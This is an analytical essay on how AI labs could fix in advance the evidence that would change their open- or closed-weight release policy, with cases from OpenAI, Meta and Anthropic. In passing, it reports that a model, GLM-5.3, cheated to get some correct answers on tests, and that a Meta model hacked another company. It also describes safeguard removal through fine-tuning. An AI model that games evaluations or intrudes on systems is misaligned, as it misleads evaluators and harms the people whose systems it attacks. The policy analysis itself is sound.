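# Pre-specifying the evidence that would change an AI lab's release policy

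## What it means to fix the evidence for a release decision in advance

A company that trains a large AI model has to decide who gets a copy. In an open-weight release, it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. In a closed release, it keeps the weights on its own servers and only lets others use the model there. A lab's release policy is its general practice in choosing between the two. Several labs, including Meta, have reversed their release policies and given their reasons only when they announced the change.

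Pre-specification would reverse that order. Before the evidence arrived, a lab would state which observations would lead it to publish weights and which would lead it to withhold them. Most of the experience with this practice comes from medicine, where people running clinical trials can be tempted to look at the results first and then decide what the trial was meant to test.

### From closed to open

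Few releases are wholly open or wholly closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, starting with systems that outsiders may not know exist. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven. The table follows the report's list and adds a column on whether the lab can withdraw access.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example | Can the lab withdraw it? |
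|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | Nothing to withdraw |
| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API (an interface for other programs) | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further on new examples | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
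| Weights, data and code, under a restrictive licence | Also study and repeat the training | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
| Fully open | All of this without restrictions on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI), in Solaiman's classification | No |

At every level above the open-weight row, users reach the model through the lab. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the case for this "structured access": the developer can enforce its usage policies, watch for abuse and cut people off.

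A lab can also move down the table in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and studied the risks with outside partners between releases. But staging can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, found in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Many releases also come with conditions. The licences of two recent models, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, require a separate agreement from hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million (Lambert,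 2026, *Open Language Models*). Such terms are hard to enforce against anyone who means harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. For a release decision, then, the relevant question is whether the weights are public.

### The case for each, and the asymmetry

The simplest argument for publishing weights is that it widens access. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues note, so most of the world will never do it. A small group that has the weights can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting, and can run it on its own machines without sending private data to anyone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

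*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that open and closed models compete, since their shares shift with their relative price and ability. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues more broadly in *The Future is for Everyone* that safety itself depends on a balance of power, so superintelligence should be spread widely and not left to a few institutions.

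Open weights also let outsiders examine a model closely, which makes it more likely that somebody finds its flaws. Defenders can use open models too. AI agents can now find unknown security holes in software, and an organisation that cannot send its code to another company could run such an agent in-house. This last argument is the weakest of the four, since attackers can use the same agent to find holes, and Bengio and colleagues treat the balance between attack and defence as an open question.

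The risk of misuse counts against releasing weights. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. Özcan and colleagues report that even well-meaning users can weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, and standard tests may miss the damage. The developer cannot see who is using a downloaded copy or how, and cannot make anyone install a fix. In the document that accompanied gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that once the weights were out, determined attackers could optimise them for harm, and the company could neither add protections nor revoke access.

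A lab can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. It can only keep its next model closed. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the files still has them. Closed weights can also be stolen, though that would be a failure of security rather than of the release policy.

A lab that wrongly withholds a model deprives would-be users of some months of benefit but can reverse the decision at any time, whereas it cannot undo publication. Publishing may still be the better choice, because months of benefit to a great many people can outweigh a small risk, and because the model's marginal risk, the harm its release causes beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, may be small. But because publication is permanent, a lab should know what evidence it is looking for before it publishes,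 since evidence that arrives afterwards can change only the policy for later models.

### What a trial fixes in advance

Suppose a medical team tests a new blood-pressure drug on 200 patients. Half take the drug and half take a dummy pill, and nobody involved knows who has which. Before the first patient joins, the team deposits a dated plan in a public registry. The plan names the main outcome, blood pressure after twelve weeks, and the comparison the team will make. This is called pre-registration, and it lets readers check whether the finished paper matches the plan.

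Twelve weeks later the two groups have the same blood pressure. The team also recorded ten other outcomes, and patients on the drug reported fewer headaches. If the team now publishes a paper about headaches as though the trial had always been about them, it has committed outcome switching. Every number in the paper may be correct, but the team chose which outcome to feature after seeing the results. If the drug does nothing and each of ten independent outcomes has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, at least one will look significant about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The team could honestly have reported the headaches as a surprise worth a second trial if it had also disclosed the original plan.

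A stopping rule sets when the team will look at the data and what result would end the trial early. The team might plan one look after 100 patients and stop there only if the difference between the groups is so large that luck alone would produce it less than once in 200 trials. Otherwise, it continues to 200 patients. Without such a rule, the team could check every Friday and stop the first time the drug looked effective. Because luck moves the difference up and down, repeated checks give even a useless drug a fair chance of looking effective at some point.

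Labs can do all of this without running a trial. If a lab has always justified its policy by the danger of biological weapons and then defends a change by citing cyberattacks, it may have learned something new or it may have switched outcomes. A lab with no fixed review dates can wait until the evidence suits it. A registered plan obliges researchers to report a result but leaves open what anyone does about it, so a lab's rule has to go further and attach a decision to each result.

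### The parts of a complete rule

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter that Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In October 2026 Meta published the weights of one model, Muse Spark Open, and kept a more advanced one, Muse Wonder, proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Both choices fit the word "careful", but so would the reverse, or publishing both. No observation could show that Meta had broken its condition, so outsiders cannot check it. Well-meant proposals can have the same defect. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes an interviewee's suggestion for opening a system in steps: research papers first, then an API, and the weights last, "once safety is better understood". That condition doesn't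 specify who must understand safety better, or how well.

A condition that could turn out to be unmet needs seven parts, which the table fills in for an imaginary lab. The numbers are invented and not meant to be adopted.

| Part | The imaginary lab's rule |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to publish the weights of each new flagship model |
| Observation | How much help the model gives an attacker who has stripped out its safeguards |
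| Measure, and who takes it | A named outside team fine-tunes the model for four weeks, then scores it on a fixed set of biology and hacking tasks |
| Threshold | No more than five points above the best model that anyone can already download |
| Dates of review | 1 March and 1 September |
| Action | At or below the threshold, publish within 60 days; above it, keep the model closed until the next review; release the score either way |
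| Amendment | A dated public notice with reasons, 90 days before the change takes effect, and never for a model already under test |

A trigger is an observation, with its measure and threshold, tied in advance to an action. If any one part is missing, the lab regains discretion over the decision. If the rule does not name the testers, the lab can choose them once it knows what result it wants. If the rule says "consider publishing" instead of "publish", reaching the threshold does not oblige the lab to publish.

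Parts of such a rule already exist. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI's safety framework calls "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers played the attacker and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, using web browsing for the biology tasks and hacking contests for the cybersecurity ones. The resulting model fell short of o3, an OpenAI model that was itself below "High". This was a real test because it could have come out the other way. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method within limits that OpenAI set. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

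The same OpenAI paper shows why the rule should specify the comparison. The altered model stayed below the "High" threshold, but the researchers found that it might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models. A lab that had not chosen the comparison in advance could report whichever result it preferred.

More general guidance covers part of this. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) ask developers to set limits on the risk they will tolerate, make explicit go/no-go decisions, and document the options they considered and the reasons for their choice. That is good practice, but when a lab records its reasons matters as much as whether it does, because reasons written down on the day of the decision may have been found to justify a choice already made.

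Vagueness is defensible because new abilities arrive unpredictably, and a lab that bound itself in 2024 to a list of tests might now be measuring the wrong things. This is why amendment is one of the seven parts. A lab can keep room for judgement and still be required to publish each use of it, with a date and an explanation.

### Why the reasons are hard to tell apart

Fixing the evidence in advance matters mainly because labs' motives are hard to infer from their actions, since the safe choice is often also the profitable one. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) shows that better-performing models tend to have a larger share of closed components. Either caution or greed would produce this pattern, because stronger models can do more damage and also earn more. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that capable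 open models at a fraction of the price will destroy the leading labs' margins. This gives any leading lab a reason to keep its weights private, whatever it believes about the risk of biological weapons.

The coincidence also holds for labs that trail. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Ergo at 323 on an index of general ability, when anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which scored 337. A general score is a poor measure of danger, but Ergo's weights seem to have added little risk, because a stronger model was already out. For the same reason, Amazon may have had little to gain by keeping them private. The safety and commercial accounts both predict the release, so an outsider cannot tell from it which is true. An explanation published the same day adds little,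 because a lab acting for commercial reasons could give the same one as a post hoc justification, meaning a reason offered for a decision made on other grounds.

The informative cases are those where safety and the lab's other interests favor different decisions. A lab may profit from keeping a model closed even though the model passes every safety test the lab named, or it may badly want to give away a model that fails one. A rule written a year earlier commits the lab to a decision in both cases, before it knows which it will face.

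## How labs have changed release policy and what they had said beforehand

OpenAI and Meta have each changed release policy more than once. OpenAI published the weights of its early language models, kept their successors closed for almost six years, and then published gpt-oss. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, launched a closed successor in April 2026, and was publishing weights again by August. Neither company had a rule as complete as the imaginary lab's, but both had said something beforehand about what would change their minds, so readers can compare those statements with what the companies did.

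### OpenAI, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version and said it would discuss the strategy again in six months. It did so in August, when it published the third of the four sizes and said it planned to publish the largest within a few months, unless a research partner's findings or misuse of the released versions changed the plan.

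OpenAI had named a review date and two kinds of evidence, which is more than most later announcements offered, but it had not said what level of evidence would change its decision. In November it published the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported a survey by Cornell University researchers, in which readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for a version about a quarter of the size. Perhaps the more convincing text should have made OpenAI hesitate, but without a stated threshold, nobody could tell whether the result counted against release. By then two researchers from Brown University had also built and published their own copy of the full model, so withholding the original would have achieved less.

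OpenAI gave less warning of its next change. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API and gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few people could run so large a model, and a hosted service would make misuse easier to stop. In 2023 it withheld even the design details of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. OpenAI was open about its commercial motives, but it did not say what evidence would lead it to publish weights again.

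Competition from DeepSeek seems to have led OpenAI to release an open-weight model. In January 2025, within two weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In March he promised an open-weight model and said OpenAI would first test it under its Preparedness Framework. This is a frontier safety framework, a published document that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI delayed the release twice, the second time for further safety tests, and released gpt-oss in August after the hostile fine-tuning described earlier.

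OpenAI named the test four months before the release, which is to its credit. But the test determined only whether this model was safe enough to publish. It doesn't explain why OpenAI changed its policy and wanted to publish a model in 2025, when it had not wanted to in 2022.

### Meta's case for openness in 2024

Zuckerberg explained his thinking at length in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Among other arguments, he applied the balance-of-power argument of his later essay to hacking. If AI that can find security holes is everywhere, he argued, banks and hospitals can harden their systems as fast as attackers improve.

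Zuckerberg's other reasons concerned Meta's own interests. He said the company would save billions of dollars if outsiders worked out how to run its models 10% more cheaply. A good open model would also keep Meta from depending on a company that could veto its features, as Apple already could on phones. In a letter that July, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he added that publishing Llama cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business.

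Zuckerberg also told Patel that Meta had not promised to publish everything, and that it would stop if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible. Patel then asked whether Meta would give away a totally safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us", Zuckerberg answered. He could imagine that it would not help if the model itself became the product, which would make publishing it a trickier economic decision.

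Meta was therefore open about the commercial side, but Zuckerberg gave no way to measure either condition. Patel noticed this and asked what kind of change would make him hesitate. Zuckerberg said it was hard to answer in the abstract and suggested a different test, whether Meta could mitigate the bad behaviour. Patel pointed out that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the mitigation away, and Zuckerberg said that was true.

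Taken literally, the safety condition should end open releases at the first seriously dangerous ability if removable safeguards don't count as mitigation, and would almost never end them if they do. Patel later said he wished Meta would write down a concrete result that would rule out an open release, as other labs had done. Zuckerberg called that a fair point about existential risk, and said Meta was more focused on everyday harms such as fraud and violence. Meta published its first framework less than ten months later, in February 2025.

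In a July 2025 letter, Meta promised to be careful about what it open-sourced, but it didn't specify a measure there either. The letter did give some warning, more than eight months before the closed model came out. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took it at the time as a hint that the company might be preparing to scale back open-sourcing.

### Muse Spark and the reasons for closing it

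On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release the weights. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), this was a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception. On the same day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models.

In June Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a safety reason for the closed release. He told Bloomberg that the model had triggered "some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology. Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reports the remarks and adds that Meta did not think it could contain the risks in an open release.

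Meta had already published the rating that Wang cited in June. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The safeguards included refusals, systems to detect persistent abuse, and monitoring of suspicious users over time. Monitoring works only while Meta runs the model, so if Muse Spark was acceptable with it and unacceptable without it, closed release was the right answer.

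It is less clear that publishing the weights would have added much risk. The same report compares Muse Spark with three open models, identified only by letter, on the bottlenecks that stop people from making such weapons. On chemical threats Muse Spark scored 66.7 and the best open model 53.3, and on carrying out an attack both scored 92. On biological threats, the area Wang singled out, the best open model already did slightly better than Muse Spark, scoring 56.3 against 50.0.

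These are three scores from a much larger evaluation, and small differences between them may mean nothing. Meta could also reply that its framework rates a model by whether it would make an attack much cheaper or faster than in a world without frontier AI, not by how it compares with open rivals. On that standard, a "high" rating can be correct whatever other labs have published. But a lab could cite either baseline, and biology was a good reason to withhold Muse Spark only when the comparison is with a world without frontier AI.

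The commercial condition from 2024 had also changed. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* records that the next version was also available to outside developers through an API, and by August Zuckerberg was planning to let heavy users pay for extra computing. The model was becoming a product, and Zuckerberg had told Patel that openness would be harder to justify in that case. Either condition would have been enough to predict the closed release.

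### The weights come back

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights in early August. Five days later, on 10 August, it promised to publish them (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). That day it also published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg.

Glimmer's release easily fits Meta's framework. The model has 30 billion parameters, and Meta designed it to run on a laptop (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta gives it the lowest of the framework's three ratings for chemical and biological risk, which allows release without special safeguards.

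The promise about Muse Spark 1.2 is more puzzling. Meta is unlikely to have learned much about the model's dangers in five days. More likely, it had planned a staged release from the start, which would fit what Zuckerberg had said in April, but then the purpose of the closed stage is unclear. Zuckerberg explained in the essay that the company would resume releasing some open models now that "Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running".

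That reason concerns getting a new department started. If Meta had kept the model closed in April because of biological risk, one would expect Zuckerberg to have reported in August that the risk had turned out smaller, or that Meta had found safeguards that still work after publication. He reported neither. The essay argues at length that American open models must beat foreign ones, and Patience saw the release as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware the company does not control. These motives are not disreputable, but they differ from the one Wang gave in June. Both accounts can be true only if something changed in between that Meta did not mention.

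Zuckerberg did say what might change his mind again on biological and chemical weapons. Meta should adjust its strategy, he said, "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". The argument is that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it, so nobody should be confident that the danger is large. That is a fair point about base rates, but waiting for harmful examples is a weak trigger because Meta cannot recall the weights once such examples appear. Meta's own framework also set a different condition for the same risk, and both were in force in August 2026. Under the framework, Meta is meant to act on test results before release.

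On self-improving AI, Zuckerberg wrote that labs should adjust "if there is any indication of harmful behavior". Read strictly, this is a very low threshold, and Meta might already have crossed it. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that his essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. That incident need not have involved self-improvement, and Zuckerberg holds that wide access to hacking ability helps defenders most. But Meta had not said beforehand whether such an incident would delay an open release, so it could count the incident or ignore it.

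When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it had not decided whether to publish the model's weights, though it still planned to publish those of 1.2. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that Meta lacked one possible incentive to publish. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they carry systemic risk, as a model this strong probably would. Meta could reasonably be undecided, but it did not tell outsiders what it was waiting to find out.

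Later that month, The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reported an interview in which Zuckerberg criticised labs that train more advanced models and never release them, which he called "quite dangerous". The interview also made clear that Meta would not open everything. These positions are consistent, because a lab that offers a model only as a service has still released it, but they don't help predict which models Meta will open.

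Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. About nine weeks earlier, it had promised to release the weights of version 1.2 within "the next few weeks", in the words of Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), gives no version number, but the file name of its title picture includes "1-2". The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two desktop computers.

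Here Meta finally tied the publication of a leading model to a test. It gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, evaluated it under the company's framework, and found that "it met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta published detailed results in the model card, with a full report to follow. It now called the framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, after calling it the Frontier AI Framework in 2025 and the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April. The thresholds may well have changed with the name, so anyone checking the claim first has to establish which ones the model met and when Meta wrote them.

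### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face, responded with Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a general defence of open weights. Meta signed the letter while its own newest models were closed.

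Much of the letter concerns competition and cost. On safety, the signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but they repeat the familiar arguments that open weights help defenders and allow outside scrutiny. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never see. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

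Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He denied ever asking for a ban, which some people had accused the company of wanting in order to protect its business. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would be pointless because they are not the ones likely to build a weapon. He wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wrote that whether open models pose extra risk, and whether anyone can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

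Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, an attacker with a good enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well.

The signatories and Anthropic both accept that released weights cannot be withdrawn, and neither wants a blanket ban. They disagree about when to act, because the signatories would wait for evidence of actual harm, while Anthropic would act on a test that predicts it.

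Anthropic has the stronger argument here, because a lab cannot undo publication. Waiting for harm does avoid restricting a useful technology over a danger that never materialises, and laboratory tests can overstate what a criminal would manage in practice.

Amodei also did not say which result would make a model too dangerous to publish, or what counts as "sufficiently capable". Without a threshold, readers can draw whatever conclusion they prefer from a test. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and has not said what test result would lead it to publish them. Zuckerberg's essay, two weeks later, reads like an answer to labs in this position. He argued that keeping powerful models for itself concentrates power, however much a lab "rationalizes" the choice in terms of safety. He was attacking labs that keep models entirely to themselves, whereas Anthropic sells access.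 Still, it is reasonable to suspect that safety reasons are convenient for a company that sells access, and naming a threshold would be the best answer to that suspicion.

### What the written commitments say about weights

Like Patel, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked for something more definite. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It proposed an ongoing process in which the government would collect evidence on what open models can do and how far they trail closed ones, compare indicators with specified thresholds, and act if the indicators crossed them, possibly by restricting access to some models' weights.

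The NTIA report proposed the right form of rule but did not set the thresholds. Six months later President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report, and in July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan backed open weights. Without agreed thresholds, nobody could check whether the evidence supported this shift.

AI Lab Watch, a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman graded labs' safety practices, called on labs that publish weights to name a result that would make them stop publishing them.

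In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta specified beforehand, at least in form, what would change its release policy. The framework sorted models into three levels of risk. Meta would stop developing a "critical" model, not release a "high" one, and release a "moderate" one. It called the framework a first iteration and said it expected to update it.

On 7 April 2026, Meta released the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It changed the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical-risk models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". At every risk level, Meta may now proceed if it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The next day, Meta launched Muse Spark, which it rated high-risk before safeguards were applied.

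The timing raises the suspicion that Meta rewrote the rule so it could release Muse Spark, but doesn't prove it. The new version also made the "high" rating easier to reach. Previously the main question was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it is enough that the model would "substantially contribute" to one. Muse Spark might not have counted as high-risk under the old wording, in which case the old rule would have allowed Meta to publish it outright. The new instruction is also arguably more sensible, since a model that is dangerous when released openly may be fine behind good monitoring.

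Meta can be blamed for how it made the change. In the framework, it promises to record a justification for each modification in a change log, but the log carefully lists the modifications without giving a reason for any of them. There would be little to complain about if Meta had published the same text in January, with reasons. Anthropic has also rewritten its own safety policy, so the problem isn't unique to Meta.

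When Meta plans to release a model's weights, the second version of its policy requires it to assume that an adversary can train the model further. Meta must also do this itself, training the model on the dangerous subject to find an upper limit on what the model could do. In the hacking tests, a model that solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, given ten tries at each, rates "moderate or lower". Otherwise Meta provisionally treats the model as high-risk and does not deploy it until Meta has run harder tests. One example of a "high" result is breaking into a realistic corporate network from end to end without setting off its alarms.

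The biology clauses are looser. Meta's illustrative standard is that a model should refuse, or answer safely, at least 80% of the dangerous questions in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when the questioner uses known tricks to get around refusals. Muse Spark, as deployed, scored 98% on the ordinary version. But these tests measure refusal, and an attacker who has the weights will remove refusals first. A high score is therefore good evidence of how a hosted model will behave, but very weak evidence for a model whose weights are published.

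If Muse Spark Open was high-risk before safeguards, as the first Muse Spark was, whether Meta could release it depends on how Meta applies these clauses. If safeguards have to survive an attacker who retrains the model, refusal training alone could not have lowered the risk to "moderate", and under the April text Meta should have kept the model closed. If a high refusal rate is enough, Meta could publish almost any model it had trained to refuse. Alternatively, the model may never have reached "high", or the renamed framework may have different clauses. In its announcement, Meta mentions the extra safety training and the strong results but does not explain which of these possibilities led to its decision.

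Meta's framework has wider gaps as well. Meta writes that it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model because the science is young. It defines "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor", which leaves open what counts as material. The chief AI officer, who oversees the testing, can also approve the release, although Zuckerberg's essay gives Meta's independent directors power over the safety criteria. Perhaps most important here, the framework can block a release but never requires one. Meta reserves the right to consider other factors even for a model with the lowest rating. So when Meta keeps a model closed, as it did with Muse Wonder in October, no one can tell from the framework whether it did so out of caution or for commercial reasons.

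The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model that reaches "High" capability to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. Even the altered version of gpt-oss fell short of "High", so it is still unknown what OpenAI would do with an open-weight candidate that reached it.

Unlike Meta's framework, the same framework says OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It has therefore said in advance that its policy could change in response to a substitute, meaning another route to an equivalent capability, such as a rival's model. It has not said how similar the rival's model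 must be, or who would check.

In the table below, a condition is measurable if an outsider who had the relevant results could tell whether the lab had met it.

| Lab | Stated condition | Measurable? | Followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2019 | Publish the full GPT-2 within months unless partners' findings or misuse change the plan | No; it set no level for either | Apparently; published in November |
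| OpenAI, March 2025 | Test the open-weight model under the Preparedness Framework before release | Largely; "High" still takes judgement | Yes |
| Meta, April 2024 | Stop publishing if a qualitative change makes it irresponsible | No | Unclear; Wang's account of Muse Spark fits |
| Meta, April 2024 | Publish as long as it helps Meta | No | Unclear; almost any decision would fit |
| Meta, February 2025 | Do not release a high-risk model | Partly | Meta replaced the rule the day before it launched Muse Spark |
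| Meta, April 2026 | Deploy a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | Partly; firmer for hacking than for biology | Yes for the closed Muse Spark, by Meta's own assessment; unclear for Muse Spark Open |
| Meta, August 2026 | Publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks | Yes, roughly | Yes, after about nine weeks |
| Meta, August 2026 | Adjust strategy if harmful biological or chemical examples emerge | No | No known test so far |
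| Anthropic, July 2026 | Let testing decide whether open models pose extra risk | No; it named no threshold | Not applicable to its own closed models |

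## Which observations bear on the choice between open and closed

A lab could state its conditions in measurable terms using six kinds of observation: what the model can do with its safeguards removed, whether attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere, how well the safeguards hold, what misuse has come to light, how much defenders gain, and what the model costs to run. No single kind is enough to decide between open and closed release. Several concern things that help both attackers and defenders, and most depend on what the lab compares its model with.

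### Marginal risk and its baseline

Suppose a new model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. If the criminal can already download another model that helps just as much, publishing the new one makes no difference to the hospital, so its marginal risk is zero. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge open models by their marginal risk. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a formal model on that idea.

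Comparing open with closed release requires describing what would happen if the lab kept its model closed, which is difficult. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. The results of OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss, reported in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, show how much the baseline matters. According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

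On this test, gpt-oss added nothing beyond o3 and little beyond other open models. Compared with having no such models at all, it made nearly expert advice available on anyone's computer.

A closed model is a doubtful baseline for deciding whether to release an open one, because attackers cannot freely use all of its abilities. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open model Kimi K3, it switched off the safeguards of the American closed models in the comparison to measure their full ability. That is the right way to compare abilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on, so an open model that only matches them may still give attackers abilities they did not have before. The baseline should be what attackers can already use, which is the best open model plus whatever help people can extract from closed ones.

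### Ability without safeguards

Attackers can strip the refusals out of an open model, so a lab should measure what the model can do without them. A high score is a reason to keep the model closed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the threshold should be lower for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer of an open model cannot monitor users or cut them off. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, developed the framework jointly with Z.ai, the Chinese lab that makes the open-weight GLM models.

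Low scores deserve less trust than high ones. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

One reason is that testers may stop too early. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. Its description of the newer model, *GLM-5.3*, says that both share the same base model and that every gain came from further training. Yet GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai wrote that its hacking ability had developed faster than expected. Few attackers have Z.ai's engineers or computers, but the four weeks of fine-tuning that the imaginary lab allowed its testers still cannot establish the limit of what somebody will later get out of the weights.

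Scores can also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model had cheated to get some of its correct answers. However, the consultancy Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model by itself understates the danger, because attackers combine it with tools and software that let it act on its own.

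How much these errors matter depends on who the attacker is. Zhang proposes that labs describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes, including technical skill, money and time, and compares this to the plans researchers write before a trial. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to groups with a developer's resources. Publishing the weights gives all four access at once. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and share the altered model with people who couldn't remove them themselves. A lab therefore can't dismiss a danger just because removing the safeguards takes skill.

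### How far open models trail

If others will soon release an equivalent open model, keeping a model closed delays access to its capabilities only briefly. The best measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones concern hacking. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

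AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as taking a program apart to see how it works. It also had models attack simulated networks, one of which had about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the short tasks. In the simulated network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

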